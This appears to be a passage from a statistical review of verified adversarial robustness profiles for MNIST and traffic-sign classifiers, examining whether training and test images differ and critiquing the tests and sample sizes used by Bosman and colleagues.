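The Mann-Whitney test ranks all values together from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the training values to get R. Tied values receive the average of their positions, as in *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm for accurate estimation of two-sample* (2026). The statistic is U = R − n(n + 1)/2. Dividing U by nm gives the probability that a randomly chosen training image has a larger critical perturbation than a randomly chosen test image, with ties counting as half. In the toy example, the training ranks are 2, 4, 5.5,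 8 and 10, which gives U = 14.5 and a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.5 if there were no shift.

The t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error. The toy means differ by 0.008, with a standard error of 0.017. The difference is easy to interpret because it is in units of ε, and it comes with a confidence interval, here from −0.031 to 0.047. However, a few very large values can dominate a mean. Taking logarithms first reduces their influence and turns the comparison into one of ratios, but it fails for images with a recorded value of zero.

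Both tests can miss a difference in spread. For example, if a training set has the values 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 and a test set has 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, the means are equal and U/(nm) is exactly 0.5, although the test set contains by far the most fragile image. Adding more images with the same pattern wouldn't help either test detect the difference.

The Cramér-von Mises test can detect such a pattern because it adds up the squared gaps at all pooled values z:

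T = nm/(n + m)² × sum over z of [F_n(z) − G_m(z)]².

In this test and the next, the curves include images whose value is exactly z. Squaring the gaps prevents a training advantage in one part of the profile from cancelling a test advantage in another. The Anderson-Darling test also divides each squared gap by H(z)(1 − H(z)), where H(z) is the share of all pooled values that are at most z. It leaves out the largest value, where the divisor would be zero. As a result, a gap at the point where 5% of the images have failed counts about five times as much as an equal gap at the median. The Anderson-Darling test is therefore a better choice than the KS test if the concern is fragile images.

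The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves. For two sets of equal size, it equals the average absolute difference between their values when both sets are sorted and paired in order. In the toy example, four pairs differ by 0.01 and the fifth pair is identical, so the distance is 0.008. This is how far the critical perturbations would have to move, on average, to turn one profile into the other. D doesn't measure the size of the differences. Dividing all ten values by 100 leaves D at 0.2 but cuts the Wasserstein distance to 0.00008, which may be too little to matter in practice. Since random variation alone makes the area positive, its p-value also has to come from shuffling, with the Wasserstein distance in place of D. The same algorithm works for every row of the table.

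Konstantinou and colleagues propose a graphical alternative, the global envelope test. It plots the difference between the two curves at every ε and uses shuffled data to draw a band around zero. If the observed difference leaves the band anywhere, the test rejects the null hypothesis, and the plot shows the perturbation sizes at which the profiles differ. The KS test corresponds to a band of constant width, but the envelope test's band can be narrower where chance differences are smaller. The new tests detected differences more often than the KS test in every setting they simulated.

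Running several tests and reporting only the smallest p-value raises the rate of false alarms above 5%, so the analyst should choose one main test before looking at the data. A reasonable choice is the Anderson-Darling statistic, with a p-value computed by shuffling which images are labelled training and which test, reported together with the Wasserstein distance to show the size of any difference.

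### Comparing the most fragile images

A more direct way to examine the lower tail is to compare a low quantile. Kielhöfer and colleagues call this the robustness margin. For a small share σ, commonly 0.05, it is the perturbation size ε_σ for which

share of images with c(x) < ε_σ = σ.

At σ = 0.05, 95% of correctly classified images remain correctly classified under every change smaller than the margin. Robust accuracy is the share of images measured at a fixed ε, whereas the margin is the value of ε found for a fixed share.

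To find a confidence interval without assuming a shape for the profile, sort the n critical values. The number of them below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability σ. Kielhöfer and colleagues take the values at positions l and u, where

l = Binom⁻¹(α/2; n, σ) + 1 and u = Binom⁻¹(1 − α/2; n, σ) + 1.

Binom⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative binomial distribution, and α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. With 100 images and σ = 0.05, the interval runs from the second-smallest to the eleventh-smallest value and contains the true margin with 95.1% probability.

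These formulas fail for small samples, although Kielhöfer and colleagues present the interval as having at least the stated confidence. With 20 images, the interval runs from the smallest value to the fourth-smallest. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 values lie above the true 5% quantile, which makes the whole interval too high. The interval contains the true quantile only about 63% of the time. The smallest value is a valid lower limit only with at least 72 images, and with fewer the safe choice is zero. This fits Kielhöfer and colleagues' experiments, in which the method was unreliable below 20 images.

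Their second method assumes that the critical values follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal one. With μ and s for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, the limits of the interval are

exp(μ − t₁ · s/√n) and exp(μ − t₂ · s/√n),

where t₁ and t₂ are the upper and lower 2.5% points of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality −√n · Z⁻¹(σ). Z⁻¹(σ) is the σ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is −1.645 for σ = 0.05. (The published formulas compute μ and s from the raw values, but the explanation beside them correctly calls for logarithms.)

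Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on three MNIST networks by repeatedly drawing samples from about 1,000 critical values per network. The log-normal method needed about 100 images to reliably identify which of two networks had the larger margin, and the method without a shape assumption needed at least 200. The smaller sample size depends on the log-normal assumption being right in the lower tail, where few data are available to check it.

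They compared networks with each other, but the same calculation works for one network's training and test images. If the two intervals don't overlap, the margins differ. For two intervals of equal width, this criterion has a significance level of about 0.6%, which is stricter than the usual 5%, so overlapping intervals are weak evidence that the margins are equal. Shuffling the training and test labels and recomputing the difference between the two quantiles gives a test at the 5% level.

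### Values known only within an interval

So far each image has had a single critical value, but when the verifier times out, we have only a lower and an upper bound on it. Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as a relapse, has long had the same problem. A doctor may know only that a patient was healthy at one visit and ill at the next. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. Here ε corresponds to time, and the change of class to the illness.

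The Turnbull estimator finds the profile under which the observed intervals are most probable. For example, suppose that two of four images have a critical value between 0.003 and 0.005, and one has a value between 0.007 and 0.009. Because of a time-out, the fourth value is known only to lie between 0.003 and 0.009. The estimator assigns a probability p to the lower range and 1 − p to the upper one. It starts with p = 0.5 and divides the uncertain image equally between the two ranges. The lower range then holds 2.5 of the four images, so p becomes 0.625. Dividing the uncertain image again in the new proportions gives 0.656. The values converge to 2/3, which is the lower range's share of the three images with precise intervals. The method can also handle images that no perturbation on the grid could break, whose critical values have no upper bound.

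A generalised log-rank test then compares the two sets. In its ordinary form, the log-rank test goes through the values of ε in order. At each one it compares the number of training images that fail with the number expected if training and test images still surviving were equally likely to fail. With intervals, nobody knows exactly where each failure belongs, so each image gets a score instead. Let S be the share of images that survive up to a given ε, estimated from both sets together with the Turnbull method. An image with bounds L and R has the score

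[S(L) ln S(L) − S(R) ln S(R)] / [S(L) − S(R)],

where 0 · ln 0 counts as 0. Fragile images have high scores and robust ones low scores. If the training images have a lower total than almost all random relabellings give them, they are significantly more robust.

These methods assume that the bounds give no information about the critical value except that it lies between them. A verifier may violate this assumption. Suppose it can usually prove safety only up to about half of the critical value, while the attack finds a class-changing perturbation just above the critical value. The critical value is then almost always near the upper end of the interval, but the Turnbull estimator does not account for this. If one of the two sets is also harder to verify, the log-rank test result may reflect that difference in difficulty.

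A safer but less informative method is to calculate the range of D that the bounds allow. At each ε, the share of failed images is at least the share already broken and at most the share not proved safe. In the earlier example at ε = 0.15, this put the training curve between 0.30 and 0.55 and the test curve between 0.35 and 0.60. The curves could coincide there or be as much as 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 apart. Repeating this at every ε gives two limits:

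- D cannot be smaller than the widest gap between the two bands at any ε, or zero if they overlap everywhere.
- D cannot be larger than the greatest distance, at any ε, between the top of one band and the bottom of the other.

Time-outs cannot explain the difference if even the smaller limit exceeds the significance threshold, and they cannot mask a significant difference if the larger limit is below it. In the example, the threshold for 100 images per set is 0.192, so a possible distance of 0.30 leaves the question open unless the curves must differ by more than the threshold at another value of ε.

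Bosman and colleagues tested only the lower bounds. This answers a narrower question, because time-outs can make the two sets of lower bounds more alike than the critical perturbations are.

Bosman and colleagues also used the KS test to compare the lower and upper bounds for the same set of images. High p-values in this comparison are weaker evidence of precision than they seem, because the test assumes independent samples, while these bounds come in pairs and every upper bound exceeds its lower bound by at least one grid step. The width of the verification gap is a better guide to precision.

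### Testing for a log-normal shape

The KS test also has a one-sample form, which tests whether values could come from a particular theoretical distribution. It replaces the second observed curve with a theoretical one, F₀, and for large n the 5% threshold is 1.358/√n. Bosman and colleagues used it to check whether critical perturbations follow a log-normal distribution. Passing this test on both sets wouldn't show that their profiles match, since two log-normal distributions can have very different means. Two profiles can also match without being log-normal.

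The threshold is valid only if F₀ is fixed before looking at the data. In practice, analysts usually estimate its mean and standard deviation from the same data. This brings F₀ closer to the observed curve, so D is too small and the test rejects too rarely, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains. Cui and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples of 100 values from a normal distribution. With the true mean and standard deviation, the test rejected 5.1% of the samples, close to the intended 5%. With estimates from each sample, it rejected 0.0%. A larger sample doesn't help, according to *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics based on the empirical* (Capasso, Alessi and colleagues, 2008).

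The Lilliefors test corrects this with lower thresholds. One finds them by simulating many normal samples, fitting the mean and standard deviation to each sample separately, and recording how large D becomes. Refitting each time is essential because fitting made D smaller in the original data. For critical perturbations, one takes logarithms and applies the test for a normal distribution. With 100 images, the threshold falls from 0.136 to about 0.09, so a network with D = 0.11 would fail the corrected test despite passing the uncorrected one.

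This weakens one of the better-known findings about robustness profiles. Bosman and colleagues tested 12 MNIST networks with standard training and rejected a log-normal shape for only one, net_256x4. They mention no correction, and their plots show log-normal curves fitted to the same images. If they used the ordinary threshold with fitted parameters, the 11 passes are weak evidence for a log-normal shape, and the one rejection is more convincing than it would otherwise be.

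With samples of 400 training images, the KS test no longer supported a log-normal shape. A larger sample makes real departures from that shape easier to detect, and the grid may contribute as well. For the network net_256x2, a single grid step near the peak of a fitted log-normal curve would hold about 6% of the images, and a jump of that size is hard to reconcile with any smooth curve when the sample is large. Bosman and colleagues instead attribute the result to the KS test becoming overly conservative in large samples, especially with discrete data. That cannot be the reason, because a conservative test rejects too rarely.

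## What did the direct comparison of training and test images find?

In their 2025 article, Bosman and colleagues compared the training and test profiles of 28 networks and found no significant difference for any of them. The measurements are most precise for 12 small MNIST networks with standard training. However, when a team with some of the same members tested three of these 12 on ten times as many images, one network's two profiles differed significantly.

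### Twelve networks, 100 images from each set

The 12 networks are common test cases in verification research. Bosman and colleagues chose them so that their own decisions about architecture and training would not bias the result. Eleven classify more than 94% of MNIST test images correctly, and the other, nn, classifies 76% correctly.

The comparison used 100 images from each MNIST set, excluding for each network the ones it misclassified. This left 1,147 network-image pairs for the training set and 1,154 for the test set. Every network had between 93 and 100 images left per set except nn, which had 80 and 76. The search produced a lower bound on the critical perturbation for every pair. For each network, a two-sample KS test at the 5% level then compared the training and test values.

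None of the 12 tests found a significant difference between training and test images. The article doesn't give p-values or KS distances for them, but with about 100 images per set, a non-significant result means that robust accuracy on the sampled training and test images differed by less than about 19 percentage points at every ε, or 22 points for nn. Bosman and colleagues also plotted the full curves for the networks with the highest and lowest median critical values, and the training and test curves lie close together in both plots.

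### Adversarial training and other architectures

Adversarial training is the harder test, because it is designed to push the boundary away from the training images. Bosman and colleagues took the architectures with the lowest and highest median, nn and relu_4_1024, and trained each with FGSM at a radius of 0.2 and with PGD at a radius of 0.3. They again found no significant difference between training and test profiles.

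However, PGD training raised the mean lower bound on both training and test images, from about 0.03 to about 0.27 for nn and from about 0.07 to 0.29 for relu_4_1024. If it had added robustness only around the training images, the test bounds would have changed little. Most of the added robustness evidently extended to images the networks had never seen. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the 12 matches after standard training, when the networks had little robustness to generalise.

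These PGD-trained networks also show no overfitting in ordinary accuracy. The network nn correctly classified 79.9% of all MNIST training images and 80.2% of the test images, and relu_4_1024 correctly classified 78.0% and 78.2%. Both networks got about a fifth of the training images wrong, so they have hardly memorised the training set, and one would not expect a large gap between training and test images.

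All six fully connected networks for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, classified training images more accurately than test images, by 15 to 20 percentage points. One network with standard training scored 98.9% on training images and 80.0% on test images. Even so, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the training and test profiles, which show how much perturbation the correctly classified images tolerate. If we also included misclassified images, counting them as failures from ε = 0 onwards, that network's training and test curves would start about 19 points apart.

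The traffic-sign measurements are coarse. The mean lower bounds range from 0.007 to 0.027, only about two to seven grid steps. For one PGD-trained network, the average verification gap on test images was 0.029, about twice the mean lower bound of 0.015. Bosman and colleagues decline to draw general conclusions from the traffic-sign profiles.

They also compared six convolutional MNIST networks, covering two architectures with three kinds of training each. One was trained with DiffAI, which bounds the network's possible outputs for all images near a given one and includes that bound in the training loss. None of the six had significantly different profiles on training and test images. The result is most reliable for the DiffAI network, which had an average verification gap of 0.006 and mean lower bounds of about 0.15. The results for the other five are less certain because their lower and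 upper bounds differ significantly, according to the published p-values.

This table lists all the comparisons and what happened to the remaining networks:

| Data and architecture | Training | Networks compared | Correctly classified images per set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | standard | 12 | 76 to 100 | no significant difference |
| MNIST, fully connected | FGSM, PGD | 4 | 77 to 100 | no significant difference |
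| MNIST, convolutional | standard, PGD, DiffAI | 6 | 84 to 100 | no significant difference |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | standard, FGSM, PGD | 6 | 66 to 100 | no significant difference |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | standard, FGSM, PGD | none | | excluded, lower bounds mostly zero |
| CIFAR-10, both architectures | standard, FGSM, PGD | none | | excluded, many images without any answer |

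Bosman and colleagues excluded CIFAR-10 from the comparison because the verifier answered no query on many test images and the fully connected network was inaccurate, classifying at most 54% of test images correctly. For that network, the verifier answered no query on 30% of the test images after standard training, 51% after FGSM training and 62% after PGD training. For the convolutional networks, the share was between 19% and 60%.

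The comparison failed in another way for the convolutional traffic-sign networks. Their lower bounds were generally zero because the verifier could not prove any image safe even at the smallest perturbation size, so matching bounds would not have shown that training and test images were similarly robust.

These exclusions matter because a mismatch seems most likely on CIFAR-10, where Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues found a large robust generalisation gap. The study by Bosman and colleagues neither confirms nor contradicts that gap.

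### What a match would allow

Bosman and colleagues conclude that a profile measured on training images is enough to analyse a network's overall robustness. They find the match notable because training could adapt the decision boundary only to the training images. Since the profiles look alike, the amount of perturbation an image tolerates seems to depend on the network and the kind of image, and hardly on whether the image was in the training set. The PGD results fit this explanation, because training produced a large gain on both sets.

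They also argue that a modest number of images is enough. When they checked 400 more training images, the mean critical value changed by at most 0.005 for each of the five networks. Processing 100 images takes about eight days per network, while the full MNIST training set would take 13 years.

The second conclusion doesn't depend on the first, because a random sample describes the population it came from whether or not training and test images have the same profile. By the inequality from the discussion of the null hypothesis, there is a 95% probability that the curve for 100 random images lies within 14 percentage points of the population's curve at every point. For 400 images, the margin is 7 points. This is precise enough to tell a robust network from a fragile one, but not to find a weakness that affects one image in a thousand.

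Training images can replace test images only if the two profiles match, and 12 non-significant tests with about 100 images per set are limited evidence that they do. The substitution also has little benefit, because developers normally have held-out images and a verifier takes about as long on either kind. The finding is more interesting for what it suggests about training than as a way to save work.

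### Ten times as many images

*A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, a separate study by Bosman, Münz and colleagues, provides a stricter test of whether training and test images match, although its aim was to find out whether some digits are easier to attack than others. They drew 100 random images of each digit from each MNIST set, giving 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. They used a complete verifier to measure critical perturbations for three of the same 12 networks: net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024. Only about 2% of the network-image pairs had missing answers. With samples of this size, an observed gap of about 6 percentage points is significant, compared with 19 points before.

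For net, the training and test profiles differed significantly. For the other two networks, they did not.

The two results for net are compatible, because the 2025 article used only 99 images per set. If the true gap is around 10 points, a KS test with 99 images will usually miss it, while one with nearly 1,000 will almost always detect it. The difference found for net might also be a false alarm. With three tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 14%.

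The tests for individual digits make it less likely that a false alarm is the full explanation. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared training and test images for each digit and each network, making 30 comparisons. They report seven significant differences in the text, but eight of their p-values are below the 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce one or two. Two of the p-values are below 0.0005, for the digit 1 in net and the digit 3 in net_256x4. Both would remain significant after dividing the threshold by 30, a standard and cautious correction for running 30 tests. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since an unusual batch of images could affect several networks, and the digits 0, 1 and 3 each account for two of the eight differences.

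The paper also measured a targeted version of the critical perturbation, the largest change that cannot turn a 9 into one particular other digit. This gave 27 more comparisons of training and test images. Four were significant according to the text, although the listed p-value for one of them is 0.052. The clearest difference was for net when the target digit was 3.

Of the three networks, net also had the largest difference in ordinary accuracy. It classified 996 of the 1,000 training images and 975 of the test images correctly, compared with 988 and 974 for net_256x4, and 929 and 935 for relu_4_1024. Greater robustness on the training images would fit this pattern, because a network that fits those images closely has more opportunity to leave a margin around them. But three networks are too few to establish this, and Bosman, Münz and colleagues do not report which of the two sets was more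 robust. They stress that the training and test profiles look very similar in many cases, though profiles can look similar even when a large sample reveals a small difference.

The conclusion for these MNIST networks must therefore be narrower than the 2025 article's. The training and test profiles are too similar to distinguish with 100 images per set, but for at least one network they are probably not identical.

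### Earlier versions and replications

The 2025 article extends a 2023 workshop paper. The workshop paper already covered both training and test images, since Bosman, Münz and colleagues used its values for both to choose their three networks. It is not among the seven papers in the workshop's published volume, *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), so the journal article is the version to rely on. The article's abstract states the finding only for the 12 MNIST networks with standard training, and the claims about adversarially trained and convolutional networks appear in the body.

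No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison with a complete verifier. A replication could start from the published networks and data and use ADA's *VERONA* to compute the profiles. The fastest of the 12 networks to analyse, net_256x2, took about 15 minutes per image, so 1,000 training and 1,000 test images would take roughly three weeks on similar hardware, or less if several searches ran in parallel.

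Another researcher's attack results suggest a similar conclusion. *Adversarial robustness* (Sutton, 2024) lists two success rates for an attack on each of three datasets, apparently one for training images and one for test images. The rates are 91.9% and 90.0% for CIFAR-10, 53.6% and 53.0% for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 77.5% and 77.0% for traffic signs. These differences are small, but two sets of images can have the same success rate and still differ in how large the successful perturbations are.

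### The shape of the profiles

For 11 of the 12 MNIST networks with standard training, the KS test did not reject a log-normal shape. Bosman and colleagues present this as contradicting J. Liu and colleagues (2023), who reported that critical values for some networks seemed to follow a normal distribution and used this to check a network's inputs. The conflict is milder than it sounds, because J. Liu and colleagues made the claim only for some of their networks, which included CIFAR-10 networks, and estimated the critical values with an incomplete verifier.

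A normal distribution is symmetric and extends below zero, but critical perturbations cannot be negative. On the training images, nn's critical perturbations had a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022, so a normal distribution with these values would put about 9% of the images below zero. A log-normal distribution contains only positive values and has a long right tail. However, the evidence for it is weak if the test used fitted parameters without a correction.

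Bosman and colleagues suggest that the shape may come from the network's gradients, which earlier research found to be nearly log-normal in networks with standard training. A simple approximation shows how the two could be linked. If the network is roughly linear near an image, then in the l∞ norm

critical perturbation ≈ lead of the true class / sum of the absolute slopes of that lead,

where the lead is the true class's score minus that of its closest rival, and there is one slope for each pixel. If the lead and the sum of slopes together follow a log-normal distribution, so does their ratio. A log-normal sum of slopes is not enough by itself, since the lead also varies from image to image. Bosman and colleagues say that the exact effect of the gradients is unknown.

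The log-normal shape no longer fit the fully connected MNIST networks after adversarial training. After FGSM training, the statistical test rejected it for both architectures on both training and test images. After PGD training, the test rejected it for nn on both sets, but for relu_4_1024 only on the test images. This split is consistent with the finding that the training and test profiles of relu_4_1024 don't differ significantly, because two very similar samples can fall on either side of the threshold when each is compared with a log-normal curve. The traffic-sign networks showed no consistent pattern either. One of their two fully connected architectures failed the test after standard training and passed it after both kinds of adversarial training.

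Two numbers are enough to describe a log-normal profile, and Kielhöfer and colleagues use this to estimate the robustness margin from about half as many images. The results after adversarial training suggest that this shortcut is least reliable for networks trained to be robust.

### Do networks agree on which images are fragile?

A profile records how many images have each critical value, but not which images they are. Suppose one network has critical values of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 on four images, and a second has 0.06, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.04 on the same images in the same order. Their profiles are identical, but knowing which images are fragile for the first network doesn't help us predict which are fragile for the second.

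Bosman and colleagues measured this kind of agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two networks rank the images in the same order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated, as in the example. For each pair of the 12 networks, they used the images that both classified correctly:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Lowest correlation | 0.18 | 0.13 |
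| Highest correlation | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The correlation was lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs of networks. For relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, it fell from 0.74 to 0.27. Networks with similar architectures tended to agree more, and nn, the least accurate network, agreed comparatively little with the rest.

So training and test images differ in a way the profile comparison does not show. Bosman and colleagues infer that training tends to make different networks similarly robust on the same training images, and less so on test images. They add that this doesn't make the networks less robust on test images overall. Training could move the decision boundary further from some training images and closer to others, in much the same way for every network, without changing the overall profile. In that case, the training images would have influenced the boundary even though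 the profiles match.

The 12 matching profiles provide less evidence than 12 independent experiments would, because all the comparisons use the same 100 training and 100 test images, and the networks partly agree on which images are fragile. An unlucky draw of images would therefore skew many of the comparisons in the same direction.

The same problem applies to the difference between 0.55 and 0.39, because all 66 pairs depend on the same 200 images. Bosman and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. A suitable test would keep each image's 12 critical values together, randomly relabel the images as training or test many times, and recompute the difference between the two averages each time.

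## What could a non-significant result have missed?

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test profiles for any of 28 networks, but with at most 100 images per set they could detect only large differences. For the 12 MNIST networks with standard training, the mean critical perturbation was about 7% higher on training images than on test images. This gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

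### How large a difference could 97 images reveal?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. In the comparison of the 12 MNIST networks, a typical network had about 97 correctly classified images in each set. With samples of this size, the KS test gives a significant result only if the two curves differ by more than 0.195 at some ε.

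What this means for critical perturbations depends on how widely they vary. Bosman and colleagues give standard deviations for five of the 12 networks, ranging from 0.015 to 0.038. Suppose that a network has a standard deviation of 0.036 and that its training images tolerate 0.005 more than its test images on average, a difference they recorded for three networks. A t-test divides this difference by its standard error:

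0.005 / (0.036 × √(2/97)) = 0.97.

The test needs a ratio of about 1.96. The observed difference varies by chance around the true one and is large enough in only 16% of studies, so about five studies in six would miss the advantage. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each set needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.036 / 0.005)² ≈ 810 images.

These figures are for a t-test, and the KS test would probably do no better. If the critical perturbations follow a bell-shaped curve, a shift of 0.005 separates the two profiles by only 0.055 at the widest point, less than a third of the threshold. The table shows how both tests improve with more images, again for a standard deviation of 0.036:

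| Images per set | Smallest significant KS distance | Chance that a t-test detects a mean difference of 0.005 | Mean difference that a t-test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.195 | 16% | 0.014 |
| 400 | 0.096 | 50% | 0.007 |
| 800 | 0.068 | 79% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 87% | 0.0045 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | over 99% | 0.0014 |

The true KS distance could also be larger than the observed one. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) bounds the error in the observed distance, even when the two underlying curves differ. With 97 images per set, the observed distance is within 0.23 of the true one with at least 95% probability, so an observed distance just below 0.195 is compatible with a true distance of more than 0.4. With 1,000 images per set, the margin is 0.07. The 0.4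 figure is a worst case, because the bound is conservative and the curves that Bosman and colleagues plotted lie close together.

The KS test can detect some differences with samples this small. In their study of individual digits, Bosman, Münz and colleagues used 81 to 100 correctly classified images per digit for the network relu_4_1024. They compared every pair of digits, once on training images and once on test images, and 72 of the 90 comparisons were significant. For this network, the digit an image shows evidently matters more than whether the image was used in training.

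### The published means favour training images

Ten of the 12 MNIST networks with standard training had a higher mean critical perturbation on training images than on test images, and the other two had equal means. Averaged over all 12 networks, the mean was 0.059 on training images and 0.055 on test images. If the networks were independent experiments and there were no true difference, the chance of all ten unequal pairs differing in the same direction would be 2 in 1,024.

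But the networks are not independent, because they share the same images. The average correlations between them, 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, indicate how much this matters. When the values of 12 networks have an average correlation ρ, averaging over the networks reduces the variance to

(1 + 11ρ) / 12

of its value for one network, instead of to 1/12. This gives 0.59 for the training images and 0.44 for the test images. The 12 networks together are therefore worth about two independent ones. With a typical standard deviation of 0.03, the average difference of 0.004 has a standard error of about 0.003 and a p-value of about 0.2. (The published correlations are between ranks, so this is only an approximation.)

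The means are also uncertain, because a second table in the 2025 article gives different test results for two of the 12 networks. For relu_4_1024, the test mean is 0.073 instead of 0.068. The number of test images and the lowest test value also differ between the tables, and in the second table all three test figures equal the training figures, which suggests a copying error. For nn, the test mean is 0.031 instead of 0.027, slightly above the training mean of 0.030. With the second table's values, the training mean is higher than the test mean for eight of the 12 networks instead of ten, and the average difference falls to 0.003.

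At least one accuracy figure also looks wrong. Bosman and colleagues list a test accuracy of 99.6% for the network net, but Bosman, Münz and colleagues report at most 99.0% for any single digit, and overall accuracy can't exceed the accuracy on the best digit. The networks and data are public, so recomputing the comparison from the individual critical values would be more reliable than any calculation from the printed means.

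Among the adversarially trained networks, relu_4_1024 after FGSM training had the largest gap in favour of training images, with mean lower bounds of 0.244 on training images and 0.223 on test images. This difference would be significant in a t-test if the standard deviation were below about 0.075, but the article doesn't report it.

### The most fragile images

A KS test can overlook differences at the lower end of the profile, such as a test image with a much lower value than any training image. For the same FGSM-trained network, the lowest recorded value was 0.077 among 97 training images and 0.017 among 100 test images. For convSmall, a convolutional MNIST network, the lowest values after PGD training were 0.117 among 92 training images and 0.019 among 100 test images.

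The KS test gives very little weight to a test image with a lower value than every training image, since each of the 100 test images raises the test curve by only 0.01. As many as 19 test images could have had values that low without making the difference significant, as long as the curves were no farther apart elsewhere. Bosman and colleagues don't report how many did.

A minimum on its own is very noisy. For the lowest of 100 random values, the 95% range runs from about the most fragile 1 in 4,000 images to the most fragile 1 in 28. If two samples of equal size come from the same distribution, the lowest value overall belongs to the test sample half the time. The chance that the two lowest values both belong to it is about a quarter, and each further image roughly halves the chance. Six test images would have to fall below the lowest training value for the difference to be significant at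 the 5% level.

Other networks show the opposite pattern. For convMedG, another convolutional MNIST network, the minimum after PGD training with radius 0.3 was 0.059 on training images and 0.137 on test images. After standard training, the values were 0.013 and 0.047. Of the eight MNIST networks trained with FGSM, PGD or DiffAI, six had the higher minimum on training images and two on test images. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time even if the networks were independent. Among the 12 fully connected networks with standard training, the training minimum was higher in five, lower in four and equal in three.

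Time-outs make some of these minima hard to interpret. Almost every convSmall test image had a critical termination after PGD training, so the value of 0.019 may mark the point where the verifier ran out of time on one image, and that image might tolerate a much larger perturbation. The result for the FGSM-trained relu_4_1024 is more convincing because its average verification gap was only 0.003. That gap and the difference in its means make the network a good candidate for a larger study.

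Such a study should choose a small ε in advance and compare the shares of training and test images that fail at it. Suppose 1% of training images and 5% of test images fail. With roughly 280 images per set, a direct comparison of these shares has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A KS distance of 0.04, which is the same gap, becomes significant only with about 2,300 images per set.

### When the grid is too coarse

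Bosman and colleagues used a grid with steps of about 0.0039 for the traffic-sign images. For GTSRB 6_256, a fully connected network with standard training, they recorded mean lower bounds of 0.009 on training images and 0.008 on test images.

Critical perturbations of 0.0075 and 0.0045 are both recorded as 0.0039, although the first is two-thirds larger. If every training image had the first value and every test image had the second, the true KS distance would be 1, but the measured distance would be 0.

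Profiles are normally much wider than this. The recorded curves are still correct at the grid points and miss only what happens between them. For example, suppose the training values are log-normal with a mean of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and the test values are 15% smaller. The largest distance between the true curves is 0.13, and the largest at the grid points is 0.12. The main problem here is sample size rather than the grid, because a distance of 0.13 is not significant with 100 images per set.

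The grid is more likely to hide a difference that is confined to a narrow range of ε. The published means are also rounded to three decimals. GTSRB 7_1024, the other fully connected traffic-sign architecture, has a mean of 0.007 for both sets after standard training, but the unrounded means could differ by almost 0.001, about a seventh of their size.

### What leaving out misclassified images can hide

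Leaving out misclassified images matters little for the MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues tested, whose accuracy on training and test images differs by at most about two percentage points. It matters much more for traffic signs. The GTSRB 7_1024 network with standard training correctly classified 98.2% of training images but 79.4% of test images, even though its mean critical values were equal for the two sets.

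Counting the errors would put the two curves 0.19 apart at the start, but even this gap could have gone unnoticed. In the samples, the network correctly classified all 100 training images but only 89 of the 100 test images, so the curves would have started 0.11 apart. With 100 images per set, a KS distance of 0.11 is not significant, although comparing the two accuracies directly gives a p-value of 0.0007.

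Dropping errors can hide a difference in robustness completely. Suppose that each additional 0.0015 of perturbation causes the model to misclassify 19% of the training images it still classifies correctly. The mean critical perturbation is then about 0.007. Suppose also that training moved the decision boundary 0.0015 farther from every training image but no farther from comparable test images. About 19% of the test images then lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and the analysis drops them as errors. Among the rest, each additional 0.0015 again causes 19% of the images still classified correctly to be misclassified, so their critical perturbations have the same distribution as those of the training images.

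The two profiles are now identical, although every training image gained 0.0015, about a fifth of the mean. The advantage shows only in accuracy, which is 100% for training images and 81% for test images. GTSRB 7_1024 has similar accuracies. That doesn't prove the same thing happened there, because its profile may have a different shape and many of its errors may be far from the boundary.

Counting misclassified images as robustness failures would mix accuracy with robustness. A study should therefore publish the robustness profile of the correctly classified images along with the training and test accuracies, so that readers can calculate robust accuracy over all images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues also leave misclassified images out of their profiles but note that robust accuracy has to include them.

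### Which images and which networks?

Bosman and colleagues do not make clear whether they used the first 100 MNIST images of each set or a random 100. According to the notes that accompany MNIST, the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. If the study used the first 100, its test sample could look more robust than the whole test set, which would hide part of any robustness advantage of the training images.

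The published accuracies allow a rough check of whether the sampled test images were typical. On average, the 12 networks correctly classified about 96% of the sampled images and 95% of the whole test set. The sample may have been slightly easier than the whole set, but chance could easily explain a one-point difference.

The mix of digits is another source of variation. A random sample of 100 images contains ten of each digit on average, with a standard deviation of three. If one digit tolerates 0.03 more than the others, and the training sample contains four more images of it than the test sample, the training mean rises by 0.0012 relative to the test mean. That is almost a third of the average difference between training and test images. Sampling the same number of images from each class removes this source of error, and Bosman, Münz and colleagues did this with 100 images per digit.

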